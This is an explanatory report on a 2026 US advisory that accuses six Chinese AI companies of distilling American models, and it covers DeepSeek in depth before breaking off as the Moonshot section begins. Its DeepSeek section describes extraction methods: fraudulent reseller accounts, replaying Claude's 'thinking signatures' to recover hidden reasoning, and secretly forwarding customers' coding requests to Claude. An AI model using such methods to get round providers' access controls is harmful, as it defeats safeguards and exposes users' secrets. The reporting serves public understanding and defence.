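# The Six Chinese AI Companies Named in the September 2026 US Advisory on Distillation

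## The advisory and its charges against the six companies

On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their artificial intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of answers from American models, against the American providers' rules. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). They made the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another.

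An advisory of this kind gives a warning and recommendations but imposes no penalties or obligations. The agencies cleared this one for unrestricted sharing, and it circulated through the usual channels for security bulletins. WaterISAC (2026), which relays threat information to American water utilities, passed it on two days later under its serial number, AA26-251A. CISA said the purpose was "to raise awareness" of the campaigns, in an announcement that appears in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*.

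The agencies advise US AI companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, and to compare findings with one another and with the cloud platforms and resellers that carry their models. They also advise providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected offenders, so that the answers are less useful as training material. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a provider would be acting on suspicion alone, and that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without finding out.

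Penalties would have to come from elsewhere in the government. One option is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-October, no company had been listed over distillation, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, but for its alleged part in Chinese military modernisation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. A newer Commerce Department rule, in force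 since 19 November 2026, limits Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule applies whether or not a company has distilled anything.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Suppose someone asks the teacher how long a full 240-litre tank takes to drain to a quarter full at 15 litres a minute. The teacher writes that a quarter of 240 is 60, so 180 litres must drain away, and 180 divided by 15 is 12 minutes. The student's developer stores the question and the worked answer as a pair.

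During training the student reads the question and has to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Where the student gave a low probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote, the training program adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the probability rises. In symbols, the program tries to make the sum

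−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

as small as possible, where x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns. A single pair teaches next to nothing. After some hundreds of thousands, on many kinds of problem, the student tends to set out and solve new problems the way the teacher does. Its developer never needs to see the teacher's own parameters.

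A modern language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, or into an agentic one, which can use tools to carry out tasks of many steps, such as editing and running code. Most of the distillation at issue in the advisory happens in post-training, where it can be done in more than one way. The tank example is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A teacher model can also be used in RL, to write the tasks or score the attempts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported both uses of Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

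The steps in the teacher's answer about the tank are a short chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A student learns far more from them than from the bare "12 minutes", because they show a method that also works for other tanks. Providers often hide this reasoning from users, partly to protect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

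How easily an outsider can distil a model also depends on how its owner releases it. The owners of most American frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, keep the parameters on their own servers. Customers pay to use such a model through the provider's API (application programming interface), which receives requests from their software and returns the model's replies. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its owner cannot count requests or cut anyone off.

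### Permission, contract and law

The agencies object only to "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of other companies' restricted models. They call distillation itself "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", and Anthropic notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, made a similar distinction in July 2026. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he defended making smaller, more efficient models and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorisation.

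These definitions depend on permission and concealment, and then on scale, rather than on any difference in the training itself. A student learns from the pair about the tank in the same way whether or not the teacher's owner agreed to it. Scale is a matter of degree and is the hardest of these tests to apply to a borderline case.

Lack of permission is first a contractual issue. The agencies write that the Chinese companies gained unauthorised access, "consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use". Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab that uses Claude commercially breaks the rules before it trains anything. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaches its terms, and may be able to sue, but the breach alone is not a crime.

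News reports have been inconsistent about whether distillation is illegal. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the government accused the companies of acting "illegally". Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes distillation as not illegal and as common outside China too. Reuters is right about the technique, but whether a particular campaign broke some other law is unsettled. A legal analysis published in Just Security in March 2026 examines the laws that might apply. American law protects trade secrets, but no court has settled whether a model's answers to paying users can count as secrets, even when someone collects them systematically. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, may fit better, because the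 accusations involve false credentials. Under either law, prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to make intentional distillation in breach of terms a crime, which suggests that existing law did not clearly do so.

Anthropic says that the resellers who supply Chinese labs open accounts with stolen credit cards and access keys. Using a stolen card is an offence whatever it buys, but by this account the resellers use the cards, not the labs. Showing that a lab was also guilty would take evidence of what it knew about its supplier.

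### The charges against all six

The agencies write in their summary that the six companies have "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from US frontier models since at least late 2024. An exchange is one request to a model and its reply. The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to the agencies, the companies accessed the models through resellers and pooled accounts, which obscured who was sending the requests.

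The starting date fits DeepSeek better than it fits the group. The agencies date only DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024. They date Moonshot's from mid-2025 at the latest, and those of Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun from late 2025. For Z.AI they say only that it had taken its data by mid-2026. The advisory's totals, given as "millions", are also imprecise. Anthropic's September counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI add up to more than 189 million exchanges with Claude alone, all between May and July 2026. "Millions" is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, and it is probably too low.

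The agencies also claim that distillation is "the critical core" of the companies' model development. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. A large, well-organised effort does suggest that a company values what it collects, but the number of requests cannot show how much worse its model would have been without them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published a few months before the advisory, supports sanctions on the Chinese labs and accepts that the campaigns must be valuable to them. It nevertheless found that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one lab.

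The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state, saying they believe the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that they allege only awareness, and with a hedge. Direction would mean that officials ordered or planned the campaigns, or at least set their targets. That would be a much heavier accusation, because it would turn a dispute between companies into an act of one state against another. Other outlets have blurred the distinction. CyberScoop paraphrases the agencies' position as tacit encouragement without direction, but encouragement is more than awareness. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors", although the White House had spoken of foreign entities principally based in China, a phrase that describes their location rather than who supports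 them.

For each company, the agencies give a period and name US models that it allegedly used. For most, they also list the skills it sought, such as software engineering or long chains of reasoning. These details don't show how the agencies reached their conclusions. Outsiders can still test the charges in one way, by comparing public release dates, because a model cannot have learned from another that came out after it. Anthropic has been more open about its own method. It attributed campaigns to particular labs by matching network addresses, data attached to the requests and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other firms that had seen the same actors confirmed its findings. However, outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

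### From Anthropic's first disclosure to the advisory

OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly made similar charges earlier in the year. In a February 2026 letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, which has long supported export controls on advanced chips, also used the announcement to defend them. It argued that the progress of Chinese labs, which some people cite as proof that the controls fail, depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models.

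On 23 April, Kratsios, who also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records the document, known as NSTM-4. Kratsios wrote of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, principally in China, but named no company. He promised only that the administration would share information with US AI companies, help them coordinate and develop good defensive practice, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. A day earlier, according to Just Security, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to investigate such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible,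 and would permit but not require sanctions against them.

On 24 April the State Department sent a cable to American diplomatic posts around the world, according to Reuters, which saw it (GMA News, *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*). The cable told diplomats to warn foreign governments about the risks of models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". It mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same companies that Anthropic had accused in February, and a separate message went to Beijing. According to the cable, distilled models seem to match the originals on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance". Kratsios had likewise called distillation a fragile foundation. These claims are a little hard to reconcile with the agencies' warning in September that distillation threatens American technological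 leadership. Both can be true if cheap, slightly worse copies can still win customers, or if many such copies together narrow the gap, but the worse the copies are, the smaller the threat.

The advisory extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In the same month, Anthropic published a second account of distillation as part of a broader report on misuse of Claude. It describes campaigns that Anthropic says it has detected since February and attributes with high confidence to seven Chinese labs. The advisory also names five of these labs, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. StepFun is the only company in the advisory that Anthropic's report does not name.

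| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | State Department cable, April 2026 | Advisory, September 2026 | Period of Anthropic's September count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | named | named | named | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | named | named | named | May to July |
| Alibaba | – | – | named | May to July |
| MiniMax | named | named | named | named, but no count |
| StepFun | – | – | named | not named |
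| Z.AI | – | – | named | 17 days in June and July |

The differences in the last column make it risky to rank the companies by their totals. Anthropic counts over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's took place within two weeks. DeepSeek therefore averaged about 860,000 a day, against about 250,000 for Moonshot if its count covers all of May, June and July. Daily averages are also an imperfect comparison, because those two weeks may have been unusually busy for DeepSeek.

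Exchanges also vary in size, from a one-line question to a coding task with thousands of lines of context. Not all the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to a lab produced answers for a student model to imitate. In some, Claude graded another model's work or cleaned data that the lab already had. The counts also exclude requests to GPT, Gemini and Grok. The figures come from Anthropic, which alone holds the logs behind them. It therefore has the best view of the traffic, but as a competitor of the accused companies, it also has a commercial interest in how the public understands that traffic.

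### The Chinese government's replies

China's embassy in Washington had dismissed the White House memorandum in April as "baseless allegations" and said Beijing took the protection of intellectual property seriously, according to GMA News. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. The Next Web also reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

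China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fuller answer on 9 September. It called the accusations "groundless and without legal basis", in the English wording of the state news agency Xinhua's report, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of politicizing a normal technical and commercial matter to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The spokesperson also said that some US companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and spoke of double standards.

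Much of the ministry's statement defends distillation as legitimate, which the agencies had already conceded. Xinhua's report of the statement contains no answer to the more specific allegation that the companies used disguised accounts to reach models closed to them. The comparison with American firms is also weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers have released many of their models with open weights under permissive licences, and a US company that distils one of those has no need to disguise its access. The ministry's legal position is stronger, since the agencies base their charge on terms of use and no court has yet tested the trade-secret argument.

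The accusation of double standards also has support in the United States, on different grounds. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security takes the objection seriously but answers that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts, whereas the Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts to get around access controls and work in a country where commercial AI can pass to the military. This is a fair reason to treat the cases differently on national security grounds, but it is weaker support for the claim that taking a model's answers without permission is worse than taking an author's books.

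The ministry offered to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. On 20 October it protested again, after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. In that statement, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry also condemned new American sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that those sanctions fell on five firms with links to a former Google engineer. None of the five is among the six companies in the advisory.

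## DeepSeek and its R1 and V3 models

DeepSeek is an AI research company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It publishes open-weight models and runs a free chatbot. The NSA, CISA and FBI give its legal name as DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Technology Research Co., Ltd.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which trades on the predictions of computer models. High-Flyer reportedly manages more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) and earns about 5 billion yuan a year, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026). For its early research, DeepSeek relied on the fund's stockpile of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models.

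DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share of that first round, and that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest other backers. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) explains that Liang already held more than 80% of the company, directly and indirectly, and that leading the round kept him in charge. *DeepSeek投后估值接近4000亿元* (投中网, 2026) also lists 国智投, a state-backed investor in AI, among the participants.

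The main reason for raising money was the cost of computing. 虎嗅网 estimates that a single training run for V4, the company's 2026 model, costs more than $500 million, which would be most of a year's profit at High-Flyer. By July DeepSeek was talking to new investors at a valuation of about $71 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in 智东西's *估值4814亿！曝DeepSeek启动第二轮融资，V4正式版要来了* (2026). In September 刘's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026) cited reports that the company was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. DeepSeek had not commented on the reports. A listing would oblige it to publish audited accounts, which would give outsiders a better measure of its costs than they have now.

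Liang describes commercial products as by-products of research. According to 李 (2026), in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, he told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that the main route to artificial general intelligence ran through chains of thought, agents and continual learning. American companies accuse DeepSeek of extracting chains of thought and agentic skills in particular, which matches these stated priorities. DeepSeek has since moved further into products. In October it put its website, app and developer platform into one division under Cui Tianyi, a former employee of the trading firm Jane Street. The division also runs DeepSeek Harness, an agent program that had 1.54 million daily users by 4 November.

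### The models from V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and a routing component that picks a few of them to process each token. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so training and running it takes far less computation than its size suggests. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data that the model stores about the text it has already processed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes these methods, and other laboratories have since adopted several of them.

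R1 followed on 20 January 2025, five days after the chatbot app. It is V3 with additional training in reasoning. Shares in Nvidia and other technology companies fell after its release because R1 seemed to rival OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model, at a small fraction of the expected cost.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in *Nature*. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a simple program marks each one. The training program then compares each mark with the rest of the group:

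Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the mark for attempt i, and Aᵢ sets how strongly the program raises or lowers that attempt's probability. Suppose the model tries the draining-tank problem four times and gets the right answer, 12 minutes, once. The right attempt is marked 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Aᵢ is then about +1.73 for the right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. After many thousands of problems, the model writes longer chains of thought and checks its own steps, because attempts of that kind succeed more often.

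This training uses no teacher model. The researchers first applied it alone to the pretrained version of V3, producing R1-Zero. The share of problems the model solved on a hard American mathematics contest rose from under 16% to over 70%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the researchers therefore added several thousand worked examples at the start, and later about 800,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. About 600,000 of those dealt with reasoning and came from an earlier stage of the same model. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. If DeepSeek used American models' answers in R1, they were most likely in these sets of examples, apart from any already in V3's training data.

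DeepSeek later released improved versions under the same names. A new V3 came out in March 2025 and a new R1, the last model to carry that name, on 28 May (DeepSeek, 2025). V3.1 followed in August and V3.2 on 1 December. The company said V3.2 performed at the level of GPT-5 and was its first model to reason while using tools. To train it for agentic work, DeepSeek generated more than 85,000 complex instructions in over 1,800 simulated environments.

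DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, with open weights and the ability to process about a million tokens of text at once. DeepSeek reported that the preview scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to 四月 (2026) in *DeepSeek Harness负责人吐槽“融资材料”吹过头*. DeepSeek launched the finished V4-Pro on 13 August and advertised "Major Agent upgrades" (DeepSeek, 2026).

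V4.1-Flash came out on 10 September, two days after the advisory. DeepSeek (2026) says it has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one, and credits part of the model's improvement to more reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's own tests V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro, and the company began sending all V4-Pro requests to the smaller model until a V4.1-Pro is ready. V4.1-Flash still trailed the best American models on graduate-level science questions, as 刘 notes. The newest model on DeepSeek's list is V4.1-Flash-1017, an update released on 17 October. The company promised "faster task completion, and shorter outputs" in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

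DeepSeek may not publish the weights of every future model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a company policy from December with separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will withhold its weights unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety. The tests must also cover the model without the filters that DeepSeek applies on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters.

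### What the agencies allege

The agencies write that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate synthetic training data, meaning text that a model rather than a person has written. The company allegedly targeted particular fields of knowledge in order to save on computing and research. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, according to the agencies, it distilled data and capabilities from twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". The twelve are:

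- from Anthropic: Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1
- from Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview
- from OpenAI: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano and GPT-5
- from xAI: Grok 4

The agencies also list nine kinds of capability. Six are clear enough: legal work, answering questions, coaching and assistance, creative and professional writing, writing from chain-of-thought drafts, and agentic functions. Two are hard to interpret, "API rule-driven tasks" and "Functional creation optimization". The ninth, "Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) optimization", is a training method rather than a capability.

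The agencies' list of capabilities does not include mathematics, although R1 became famous for its results in mathematics and programming. The listed capabilities are closer to the general examples in R1's fine-tuning, or to V3's ordinary post-training, than to the reasoning that set R1 apart.

### Testing the release dates

Most of the twelve models did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. In the table, the date for each American model is the day its maker first offered it to the public. The last column gives the first updated version of V3 or R1 released after that date.

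| Model in the advisory | Public release | Out before V3 and R1? | Next later version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | yes | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | yes | – |
| GPT-4 Mini | 18 July 2024, if GPT-4o mini | yes | – |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | no | V3, March 2025 version |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4 April 2025 | no | R1, May 2025 version |
| GPT-4 Nano | 14 April 2025, if GPT-4.1 nano | no | R1, May 2025 version |
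| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 17 April 2025 | no | R1, May 2025 version |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | no | R1, May 2025 version, 6 days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | no | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | no | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | no | V3.1, 14 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | no | V3.2, December 2025 |

OpenAI never sold a model called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". The first could be GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and the second can only be GPT-4.1 nano. Both GPT-4.1 models came out in April 2025. If "GPT-4 Mini" means GPT-4o mini, which is the reading more favorable to the agencies, three of the twelve models were available in time for the original V3 and R1.

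GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are also unlikely sources for the long, self-correcting chains of thought for which R1 became known, because they answer more or less directly. The obvious American teacher model at the end of 2024 was OpenAI's o1, available in a preview version since September of that year, but the agencies do not list it. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so a distiller would have obtained mainly its answers and summaries.

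Counting the later versions resolves part of the difficulty. If "R1" includes the version of 28 May 2025, DeepSeek had time to use Claude 3.7 and the two Gemini previews, but it could hardly have made much use of Claude Sonnet 4, which came out only six days before that version. If "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, all twelve American models were available before the last release.

This broad reading does not fit the agencies' wording, however. They describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which can only mean the original, and they say the distillation ended in mid-2025. Grok 4 just about falls within that period, and the two August models could if "mid-2025" is read loosely, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September. The experimental version of V3.2 came out the same day, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped only with the final version two months later.

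The agencies most likely combined evidence from all of 2025 and attributed it to DeepSeek's two most famous models. The models on the list may well have supplied data for V3.1, V3.2 or even V4. But the charge as written is wrong for most of the listed models, and it is weakest for the original R1. The error shows that nobody checked this part of the advisory against public release dates, but it does not clear DeepSeek of distillation.

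### The $5.6 million training cost

The agencies call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading because the figure omits the true cost of data from "extensive malicious distillation". The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplies the number of GPU hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China under earlier export rules.

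| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The number of GPU hours DeepSeek reported is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2,664,000 GPU hours, that is roughly 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or about 35% of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Well-run training often reaches that level, so the total doesn't imply that DeepSeek left out any computing.

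The price of $2 is an assumption, since DeepSeek ran V3 on its own cluster. The technical report also states that the sum covers only the official training run, not earlier research or trial runs comparing architectures, algorithms and data. The sum also excludes salaries, data preparation and the purchase of the cluster, which had 2,048 GPUs for this run alone. Together these items probably cost many times $5.6 million.

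Many commentators nevertheless compared V3's training cost with the entire budgets of American laboratories, and often gave it as the cost of R1. Just Security likewise attributes a reported cost of roughly $6 million to R1, but that sum is for V3. The additional training for R1 cost about $294,000, which 虎嗅网 cites without adding the cost of V3. The official training runs for the two models cost just under $5.9 million in total.

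The $5.6 million figure is therefore misleading as the cost of building a model like V3 from scratch, but the agencies gave a weak reason for saying so. At the end of 2024, OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output, or $10,000 for a billion. DeepSeek would have had to buy 56 billion tokens to add even a tenth to its figure. The agencies mention only "billions of tokens" for all six companies over almost two years, and resellers' discounts would have lowered the cost further.

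The agencies' objection makes more sense if the "true cost" of the data means what American companies spent developing the teacher models, which would be far more than $5.6 million. But DeepSeek avoided that cost rather than paying and concealing it, and how much it avoided depends on how much V3 learned from those models.

### The American companies' accounts

Suspicion of DeepSeek predates R1. As early as 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Sacks nor Microsoft published the evidence. Microsoft's observation fits the original V3 and R1 better than any other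 public allegation, because it concerns the right period and a provider whose models were already on sale.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". It also said that they had got around OpenAI's access restrictions by using third-party routers, services that pass requests on and can hide where they come from. This is an accusation by a competitor, and the passages that Just Security quotes do not connect the outputs to a particular DeepSeek model.

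Anthropic published its first count in the same month, reporting over 150,000 exchanges with Claude that it traced to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Groups of accounts sent requests in identical patterns, at coordinated times and with shared payment methods, which suggested that someone was spreading the work among them. Many prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible chain of thought, though not necessarily the reasoning that led to the answer.

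In other requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to provide scores for reinforcement learning. This is useful for legal questions or essays, which have no single correct answer that a simple program could check. Claude's judgement influences what the student model learns, even though the model isn't trained on any text Claude wrote.

DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, Communist Party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. DeepSeek was using Claude as a cheap way to meet a requirement of the Chinese market, which had little to do with catching up with American technology.

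The September count was far larger, at over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July 2026. Anthropic also described two new practices. One was a way around the summaries that Claude gives in place of its full reasoning. With each reply, Claude returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the full reasoning if the conversation continues. DeepSeek allegedly saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the signature back into the full reasoning.

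The other practice, according to Anthropic, targeted DeepSeek customers who used its models inside coding harnesses, programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode that let a model edit and run software. DeepSeek flagged these customers by looking for telltale strings of text in incoming requests, then secretly forwarded some of their requests to Claude Opus. The customers received Claude's answers under DeepSeek's name, and DeepSeek collected the exchanges for training.

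At list prices, serving customers this way would have been very expensive. 四月 puts the August price of Claude Opus 5 at $50 per million output tokens, about 57 times the $0.87 for V4-Pro. The practice makes more sense if DeepSeek paid much less than the list price, or if it valued the exchanges as training data. Real coding sessions are particularly useful for training because they show an expert model working on users' actual problems.

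Anthropic reports that the forwarded requests also exposed customers' secrets, including a Chinese technology company's plans for its main AI programme and working passwords for a Russian government database. The passwords came from a technician handling data for an agency linked to the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic says DeepSeek also forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. If this account is accurate, DeepSeek sent sensitive information about its own country's police and industry to an American company. That is hard to reconcile with close government supervision of the campaign, but officials may still have known in general that Chinese companies distil American models.

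The allegation about forwarding is also easier for outsiders to investigate than Anthropic's totals. Customers who kept the replies they received in July can compare them with answers from V4 and Claude, which differ in style and coding patterns. The exchanges took place much too late to have been used to train V3 or R1. They came just before DeepSeek released V4-Pro, with improvements for agents, on 13 August and V4.1-Flash in September, but Anthropic does not name the model that DeepSeek was training.

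### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek's most detailed public response to questions about OpenAI's models is in the *Nature* paper on R1 and the referee exchanges published with it. In the supplementary material, the researchers write that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they did not deliberately add synthetic text. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. They add that they did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

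This explanation is credible, though limited. By 2024 people had posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's answers online, and any company that collected web pages on a large scale would have picked some up. That would also account for why V3 sometimes identified itself to users as ChatGPT, which many people took as proof of distillation. A model can learn to do this from public web pages, even if its developer has never had an OpenAI account.

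The referees also asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure of this, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work had shown that reinforcement learning could achieve such results without OpenAI's examples. Such replications show that DeepSeek's published method works, but they cannot rule out that DeepSeek also used something else.

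The answer does not rule out distillation in post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes V3's reasoning examples to an internal version of R1. It attributes the examples of writing and simple question answering to an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, whose output people checked. That would rule out American models as direct sources of these examples, but V2.5's own training data could have included their output. Writing and question answering are among the capabilities that the agencies say DeepSeek took.

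Peer review could not settle the matter, because referees see a paper and its supporting material but not a company's account records or full training data. The paper appeared in September 2025 and covers V3 and R1, so it cannot address Anthropic's allegations about July 2026, which involve other models and much more traffic.

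## Moonshot AI and its Kimi models

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the open-weight Kimi models and sells an assistant of the same name. The NSA, CISA and FBI give its legal name as Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. Yang Zhilin founded the company in 2023 after studying language models as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University.

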